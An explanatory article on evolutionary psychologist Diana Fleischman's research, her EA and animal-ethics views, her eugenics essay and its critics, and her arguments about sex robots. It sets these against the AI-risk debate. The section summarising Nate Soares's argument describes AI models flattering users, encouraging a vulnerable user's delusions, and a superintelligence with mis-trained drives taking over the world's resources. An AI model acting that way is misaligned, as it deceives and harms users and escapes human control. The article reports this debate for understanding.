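# Diana Fleischman's public remarks on AI risk

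## Who is Diana Fleischman, and what is the debate about AI risk?

Diana Fleischman is an evolutionary psychologist who writes the newsletter Dissentient, posts on X as @sentientist and hosts the podcast of the online magazine Aporia. Evolutionary psychologists try to explain human feelings and behaviour by asking what problems these solved for our ancestors, and Fleischman has applied that approach mainly to disgust, sex and hormones. She also has ties to effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members use evidence and argument to look for ways to do the most good. Many of them consider a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence one of the world's most pressing problems, but Fleischman's best-documented remarks on AI are about sex robots.

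### Research and public work

Fleischman earned her doctorate in 2009 at the University of Texas at Austin. She worked there in the lab of David Buss, a founder of evolutionary psychology, as Razib Khan mentions when introducing her on his podcast *Unsupervised Learning*. She then joined a project at the University of North Carolina on how women's moods and behaviour change over the menstrual cycle, and lectured at the University of Portsmouth in England from 2011 to 2020. The University of New Mexico's *All Faculty* page now lists her as a research assistant professor working on evolution and development.

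Much of her academic work treats disgust as a defence against disease. If disgust keeps people away from germs, it ought to grow stronger when the body's other defences are weaker. Progesterone, a hormone that rises in the second half of the menstrual cycle and in pregnancy, weakens some immune responses. Fleischman and the anthropologist Daniel Fessler therefore predicted that women with more progesterone would take more care to avoid infection, and in 2011 they published evidence for this.

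Sex is a difficult case for this account because it exposes people to one another's germs but is necessary for reproduction. Fleischman, Hamilton and colleagues (2015), in *Disgust versus Lust*, studied this conflict in 76 women. One group rated disgusting material and then watched a pornographic clip, and another did so in the opposite order. Two more groups followed the same sequences with frightening material. The researchers used the two orders to test how disgust affects arousal and how arousal affects disgust, and the fear groups to check whether any unpleasant feeling would have the same effect. Disgust dampened arousal more than fear did, but the result is only suggestive because each group had about nineteen women.

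Her work for a general audience covers a wider range of subjects. By July 2023, when she told the British magazine Prospect that she prefers conversations that are "a little spicy", she had begun hosting the Aporia podcast. She has debated surrogacy there with the writer Louise Perry and interviewed the psychologist Paul Bloom for Aporia's *Bloom on Bloom*. Aporia bills the podcast as social science, with guests from genetics, psychology, sociology and economics. Its critics describe it very differently, as discussed below.

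### Effective altruism and animals

Much of Fleischman's involvement in effective altruism has concerned animals. She once sat on the board of the Sentience Institute, a research group concerned with widening the range of beings people care about morally. She has also joined Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income to charities they judge effective.

She is a utilitarian, so she judges actions by how much well-being they produce and how much suffering they prevent. The hosts of the podcast Psyphilopod present utilitarianism as the basic framework for her thinking about animals, and her advice on food reflects it. In 2013 she argued that vegans may eat oysters and mussels, because animals with such simple nervous systems and nothing like a brain are unlikely to suffer. She has also said that beef probably involves less suffering than chicken, since it takes about 200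 chickens to supply as much meat as one cow. She would rather persuade five people to give up chicken and fish than persuade one to become a vegetarian. Someone who considers meat-eating a violation of rights could not accept these trade-offs. A utilitarian calculates them, relying on guesses about what a chicken or a mussel feels.

Her name on X comes from the same set of ideas. Sentientism is the view that every being able to feel deserves moral consideration. Jamie Woodhouse, who campaigns for it, sums it up as "evidence, reason & compassion for all sentient beings" on the page for his 2021 conversation with her, Sentientism's *We can't understand humans without recognising that we're animals*. He says her 2018 lecture for Humanists UK helped inspire his campaign. Fleischman ranks species by how much they suffer and has criticised vegans for treating all animals as equals, which sentientism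 does not require.

She and Woodhouse also talked about meat grown from cells, which might spare animals without having to persuade the public to go vegan. They discussed the danger that people would block it because of their values, as happened with genetically modified crops. Fleischman has called such meat the best hope of preventing future animal suffering. So she welcomes at least some new technology for ethical reasons.

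### The eugenics essay and the Aporia podcast

In February 2023 Fleischman opened Dissentient with an essay, *You're probably a eugenicist*, and posted it under a milder title on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. She said she published it partly because the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the EA community had been accused of eugenics. She defines eugenics broadly, as any attempt to improve a population by influencing reproduction, and argues that most people already accept some of it, such as laws against incest or the screening of sperm donors. She thinks what people accept depends more on disgust than on risk. By her figures, the child of two siblings has a chance of over 40 percent of early death or severe impairment, and the child of a parent with Huntington's disease has a 50 percent chance of inheriting it, yet governments intervene only in the first case.

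Fleischman defended Bostrom over eugenics, and the essay is about reproduction. His name may wrongly suggest a connection to AI risk because his book *Superintelligence* (2014) did much to make AI catastrophe a subject of serious debate.

Many readers on the forum objected to the word. One thought that calling everybody a eugenicist was like hearing that taxation is theft and proudly announcing that everyone is a thief. Another made a stronger objection, that the essay moves from siblings, where most people agree with the law, to people with bipolar disorder or schizophrenia, without making clear what Fleischman would do about the latter. She answered that she was endorsing the discussion of interventions, "not any particular intervention", and that she would oppose the government intervening in the reproduction of people who want children. She goes a little further in the essay, where she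 suggests that Germany could have paid a man in an incestuous relationship to have a vasectomy instead of imprisoning him, and regrets that governments make so little use of free or paid contraception. She therefore seems to prefer incentives to force.

The essay came up again on the forum in October 2024 because Fleischman had also published it in Aporia. *Race Science Inc*, a report on an undercover investigation by the British anti-fascist organisation HOPE not hate, describes Aporia as part of the Human Diversity Foundation, a company that promotes racist ideas as science and has taken over the work of the Pioneer Fund, an old backer of eugenics with Nazi ties. The investigators name Fleischman as the part-time host of Aporia's podcast and the author of the essay.

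In *Diana Fleischman, Author of Much-Discussed Forum Piece Defending Eugenics*, Mathers (2024) brought this to the forum's attention to warn that Aporia pretends to be more moderate about race than it is. He did not call Fleischman a white nationalist or ask anyone to reject everything she had said, and he probably agreed with much of the essay. He worried that, among people who campaign for genetic enhancement, very little separates well-meaning provocateurs from far-right activists. Jeff Kaufman, another forum member, pointed out that the Aporia article and the forum essay were the same text, so readers should not count it against her twice. Mathers corrected his post and added that the article was not her only connection with the magazine. That seems right, since the hosting is a more substantial link than the article.

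### What people disagree about when they disagree about AI

Existential risk from AI is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. A wave of fraud or unemployment would not count as an existential risk. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. Timelines are estimates of when AI will match or exceed human abilities across most tasks. How hard alignment is and how soon such AI will arrive are separate questions, so someone may expect it within a few years and think alignment is easy, or think alignment is very hard but expect to have decades to work on it.

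Nate Soares is near the pessimistic end of the debate. He is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on alignment, and co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Spencer Greenberg interviewed him for Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (October 2025). Soares said that building superhuman AI soon, with anything like present methods and understanding, "would be a death sentence".

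Soares's argument starts from how developers make these systems. They write the code for a training process that uses large amounts of data to shape a large network until it predicts that data well. Further rounds of training reward the answers that people like. Developers understand this process but not the network it produces, and they cannot delete a bad habit from it as they could delete a line of ordinary software. Soares gives the example of a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users too much. OpenAI instructed it to stop, but by his account this largely failed.

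The next step in the argument is that good behaviour in training is compatible with many different drives. Suppose a model gets a reward whenever a user gives it a thumbs up. A drive to help users and a drive to please them would both earn the reward, and if no vulnerable person took part in the training, the data can't distinguish the two. The difference shows later, when the model talks to someone on the edge of psychosis and encourages the delusion. Soares finds it telling that models, when asked, correctly answer that they should advise such a person to get some sleep.

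Soares uses human evolution to explain why greater intelligence would make this worse. Natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on their genes, and a taste for sugar and fat helped them to eat well. Once their descendants had the technology, they invented junk food and birth control. Small gaps between what selection favoured and what people wanted grew as people gained more options. An AI with slightly wrong drives might similarly look fine until it became powerful, and then use the world's resources for its own ends. In Soares's account, humans would die as a side effect, even if the AI didn't hate them.

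Greenberg objected that developers had much better control over GPT-5 than over GPT-3, which looks like progress towards a solution. Soares replied that one would see this improvement whether or not developers were nearing a solution. He argued that an observer of early humans would have seen them get smarter and have more children, whether they cared about reproduction itself or only about things that happened to lead to it. One can tell the theories apart only where their predictions differ, and he thinks the strange failures support his.

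The reply is a good one, but if years of mostly helpful behaviour aren't evidence either way, the case has to rest on the failures, on theory and on the comparison with evolution. Soares grants that natural selection and the training of neural networks are different processes, and that the line between a wrong drive and a badly specified reward is blurry. Unlike evolution, developers can also plan ahead and stop partway through training to test a system and retrain it. Probably the most important point in dispute is whether their tests would reveal a wrong drive in a system much cleverer than the developers.

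Technological optimists hold that new technology, including AI, does far more good than harm and that nobody should hold it back. The American investor Marc Andreessen has been one of the most vocal since 2023, when he argued that if AI is slowed down, people will die whom it could have saved. This shifts the burden of proof, because Soares asks what happens if we build AI and are wrong about its drives, while Andreessen asks what we lose by waiting. Andreessen's question matters if the danger is small, but much less if Soares is right, because people killed by AI would not benefit from faster cures. Their disagreement over delay is therefore largely about how likely catastrophe is. People can also take a position between the two, expecting great benefits from AI and still wanting safeguards.

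### Why membership does not settle the matter

The company a person keeps is not a reliable guide to their view of AI risk. Effective altruists worry about AI more than most people, and so does the rationalist community, the circle around the forum LessWrong, whose members try to improve their reasoning and took up the subject early. But effective altruism also has large branches devoted to global poverty and to animals, and a person can spend years in either without forming a view on AI. One critic of Fleischman's essay listed problems effective altruists should work on instead of defending eugenics, including nuclear war, pandemics and poverty, but not AI. Even among those who take the danger seriously, some campaign to stop the development of advanced AI and others go to work for the companies developing it.

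A moral theory doesn't determine a person's view of AI risk either. Utilitarianism implies that human extinction would be terrible if it destroyed a great deal of future happiness, but it can't be used to estimate how probable extinction is. A utilitarian who thought the probability tiny could well side with Andreessen, because AI might relieve so much suffering. Sentientism would count the interests of an AI system that could feel, but whether a system can feel is a different question from whether it would kill anyone.

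The same goes for Fleischman's profession. Soares takes his main analogy from evolution, and as an evolutionary psychologist she would be well placed to judge whether the part about humans is right. The other part is about neural networks, and her training doesn't commit her to either side on that.

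## What has Fleischman said about AI, and does any of it concern catastrophe?

Fleischman has made no known public statement about whether AI might cause human extinction, when it will match human abilities or how hard alignment is. Her comments on the EA Forum deal with eugenics, as does much of her conversation with Khan on Unsupervised Learning, where the new technology they discuss is embryo selection, which means choosing which embryo to implant based on its genes. The Bayesian Conspiracy, a rationalist podcast, would be a natural place for her to mention AI, but its listings for episodes 133 to 162 and 195 to 201 do not name her as a guest. She could have appeared in another episode, and she also posts on X, where a passing remark is easy to miss. The lack of a known statement does not show that she thinks AI is safe or that she privately worries about it.

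She has been a guest on two podcasts connected by name to the singularity, the idea that technological progress, usually through AI, will at some point become too fast for humans to follow. One is The Feedback Loop, from Singularity, an organisation that teaches people about emerging technology. Its episode *Diana Fleischman* (2021) covers social engineering, effective altruism and our evolutionary relationship with technology and language, which might include AI. The hosts of the other, Singularity Bros, had planned to discuss the ethics of animals and of technologically altered humans. According to Podchaser's *Diana S. Fleischman*, they covered much more, including disgust and cannibalism.

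The notes for that episode do mention error management theory, which bears on catastrophe. A smoke detector that goes off when someone burns the toast is a nuisance, but one that stays silent in a fire can kill, so it makes sense to set it too sensitively. The theory holds that natural selection did the same with many human fears and aversions. Someone could use this to defend precautions against AI even if catastrophe is unlikely, or to explain why people see threats in harmless machines. Fleischman is not known to have made either argument.

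Fleischman's husband, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller, has warned publicly about AI in conversations with Liron Shapira (*Top Professor Condemns AGI Development*) and Art Keller (*Professor Geoffrey Miller, Part II*), but his views are not evidence of hers.

### The argument about sex robots

Fleischman set out her views on sex robots in "Uncanny Vulvas", an article for the online magazine Jacobite. The philosopher John Danaher interviewed her about the article in *Fleischman on Evolutionary Psychology and Sex Robots*, an episode of his podcast. She was at Portsmouth at the time, so the interview dates from 2020 at the latest, before ChatGPT was released.

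Danaher's outline of the interview gives three of Fleischman's conclusions and his objections to them, but not her replies. The reasoning that follows is standard in evolutionary psychology, and she may have put some of it differently.

It starts from what Danaher calls the investment theory of sex. To have a child, a woman must go through nine months of pregnancy and, for most of human history, a long period of breastfeeding, while a man can become a father with almost no effort. A bad choice of partner therefore did more harm to our female ancestors, while our male ancestors had more to gain from an extra partner. The theory predicts that, on average, men will be keener on sex without commitment and women will be choosier.

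Danaher spent nearly half an hour on whether this is true before he turned to robots. The best-known evidence comes from the psychologists Russell Clark and Elaine Hatfield, who had students approach strangers of the opposite sex on a Florida campus and invite them to bed. About three-quarters of the men accepted and none of the women did. Danaher asked whether such studies show how people behave in ordinary life. That is a fair question, because a woman who turns down a strange man may be thinking of her safety, in which case her refusal is weak evidence of how much she wants sex. A robot would remove most of that danger, so if fear explains much of the difference, women might take to sex robots more readily than the theory predicts.

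Fleischman's first conclusion is that men will turn to sex robots because courtship is becoming more demanding. If men want more casual sex than women want to have with them, they must compete for it, which takes money and time and risks rejection. A good enough robot would offer some of the same pleasure for the price of the machine. More men should switch as courtship becomes more demanding or robots get better.

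Danaher objected that not all men are like this, but that barely weakens a claim about averages. He also asked whether the same might be true of women, and whether courtship isn't much more of a burden for them. This is harder to answer, because women run the greater risk of violence and the whole risk of pregnancy. If the burdens of courtship push people towards robots, one might expect women to go first. An evolutionary psychologist could reply that the benefits of courtship matter too. If women more often look for a partner who will commit to them, a robot that offers only sex is a poor substitute, however safe it is.

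But the same reply could apply to men. Many of them presumably want someone to desire them, and a machine can't choose them if it is unable to refuse. How far men would switch depends on how much they want sex from courtship and how much they want to be desired, and the investment theory alone doesn't give the proportions.

In *The Case for Sex Robots*, an episode of his podcast Build for Tomorrow, Jason Feifer discussed a similar forecast with Neil McArthur, a University of Manitoba philosopher who edited a book on robot sex. Critics fear that people will get used to partners who never argue or say no, and lose patience with human ones. McArthur doubts it, because people don't always take the easy option: "Meeting people at bars is awful. People still do it." They also buy vinyl records when they could stream the music. These examples show that an easy substitute need not wipe out the original,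 but vinyl is a small part of the music market. If human courtship shrank to a similar share, Fleischman's forecast would have come true.

### Dangerous men, and everyone else

Her second conclusion is that sex robots could be used to treat dangerous men. Danaher asked whether this would embolden them instead of satisfying them. A robot might ease a violent desire if the desire works like hunger, but each use might strengthen it if it works more like a habit.

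Fleischman was working at the time on the connection between evolutionary psychology and behaviourism, the study of how rewards and punishments shape what animals do. Rewarded acts tend to become more frequent, which supports Danaher's worry. But animals also learn where an act is rewarded and where it isn't, so a man might learn to direct the behaviour at robots alone. Only evidence about what such men go on to do could settle which is right, and collecting it safely would be hard, because other people would suffer if the treatment failed.

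Danaher also suggested that the treatment might stigmatise everyone else who used a sex robot, and that it was ethically sub-optimal. The stigma would be a real harm, and it would fall partly on the lonely or disabled people who might benefit most. Whether the treatment is sub-optimal depends on the alternatives. It would be better if these men lost the desire to hurt anyone, but a utilitarian would still accept the robots if they reduced assaults and no available alternative worked as well, much as Fleischman prefers people to eat beef rather than chicken, although she would like them to eat neither.

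The objection closest to catastrophe is what Danaher calls the Futurama argument, after the animated comedy. Feifer describes an episode with a mock school propaganda film in which a boy called Billy would ordinarily work hard at his paper round to buy dinner for Mavis, the girl across the street. Once he has a robot that looks like Marilyn Monroe, he can't be bothered to cross the road. Everyone else gets a robot too, and humanity comes to an end. Danaher asked whether this reverses Fleischman's logic. If robots can remove a dangerous man's reason to attack women, perhaps they can also remove an ordinary man's reason to work, or to do anything else that might impress a partner.

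The objection has some force because both effects depend on the robot being a satisfying substitute, but they needn't be equally strong. Men also work for food, status and their children, and a robot wouldn't remove those reasons. Evolutionary theory also gives a reason to doubt extinction. If some people went on wanting children while others settled for robots, the next generation would descend from those who wanted children, and any inherited part of that preference would become more common. The population might fall a long way first, but the extinction in the joke would require nearly everyone to choose robots at once.

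Fleischman's remaining conclusion is that sex robots will also change women's sexual behaviour, though the outline leaves the direction unspecified. On a simple market view, men with an easy alternative would put less into courtship, and women who wanted a male partner would have to expect less from him or compete harder. But one could also argue that if the men who only want sex stay at home with their robots, the men still dating would be looking for a relationship, and women might find it easier to meet one who will commit. Which effect is larger depends on which men stop dating first, so the conclusion is defensible only if it does not specify a direction.

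Danaher ended by asking whether ethical objectors to sex robots underestimate the constraints of our evolved psychology. One such objector is Kathleen Richardson, a professor at De Montfort University in England who leads the Campaign Against Sex Robots. She wants people to question the idea that machines can replace significant human relationships. If the desires that sex robots would serve are very old and very hard to change, moral appeals probably won't do much to reduce demand. But that wouldn't show that her aim is mistaken or that a society must accept the product. Human beings have an evolved taste for sugar, and governments still tax soft drinks.

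### AI companions

Fleischman and Danaher were discussing physical robots, which have been slow to arrive. McArthur told Feifer that even making a robot walk like a human is very difficult. Software companions came sooner. *Study explores how virtual “girlfriend experiences” tap evolved relationship motivations* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2026) reports on a review by Désirée Popelka and colleagues, who trace paid intimacy from escorts to the subscription site OnlyFans and then to AI companions. They argue that such services are popular because they offer easy, customisable intimacy and appeal to deep desires for connection, attraction and control.

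AI companions fit Fleischman's general approach, in which a new product succeeds by satisfying an old desire. They fit the details less well, because a companion made of text and speech offers less sex than attention and affection, which a simple sex robot lacks. Such a companion might therefore appeal to women too. Fleischman and Danaher discussed Mills & Boon romances, which evolutionary psychologists often treat as a female counterpart to pornography, and a chatbot can write its user into a romance of this kind. Fleischman has made no known comment on AI companions.

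### How this compares with fear of AI and enthusiasm for it

All three of her conclusions concern robots that work as their makers intend. Any harm comes from people getting what they want, or from what other people then do. Soares, by contrast, fears a system that pursues something nobody wanted and that nobody can stop. Fleischman's claims about sex robots are compatible with a chance of human extinction near zero or as high as 90 percent. Even the extinction in Futurama's mock propaganda film would be an existential catastrophe without a failure of alignment, because the robots do exactly what their owners ask.

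Fleischman's subject overlaps with Soares's at one point. Sex robots closely resemble his examples of junk food and birth control, because they would satisfy the desire for sex without any chance of a child. Her forecast therefore supports the part of his analogy with evolution that concerns humans, but it has no bearing on the part about neural networks.

Like the technological optimists, Fleischman can imagine a technology that many people find repellent doing some good. McArthur makes a broader case for sex robots than she does. He counts sex and intimacy among the goods of human life, along with health and education, and points out that many people go without sex and intimacy because of their age, disability, looks or where they live. Feifer adds that people have panicked about machines replacing relationships before. In 1906 the composer John Philip Sousa warned that mothers with a phonograph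 would stop singing to their children. A year later a priest in Michigan preached that girls who played with teddy bears instead of dolls would not grow up to be mothers.

Yet Fleischman seems to disagree with these optimists about the facts. McArthur is relaxed about sex robots partly because he expects most people to go on seeing one another. Fleischman expects the cost of courtship to push men towards the machines, which is closer to what the critics predict, but her forecast doesn't establish whether she would welcome that. Her one clearly hopeful claim is about dangerous men and covers only one use of one product. It isn't evidence of what she thinks about Andreessen's case against slowing AI down, because a person can favour a useful robot and still want limits on the most powerful systems.

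None of her three conclusions considers the robot's own interests. Today's dolls have no interests, but if a robot could feel, a sentientist would have to consider its interests, and giving it to a violent man as a treatment would mean giving him a victim. Her 2021 conversation with Woodhouse is known for its discussion of animals and cultured meat, not of artificial minds.
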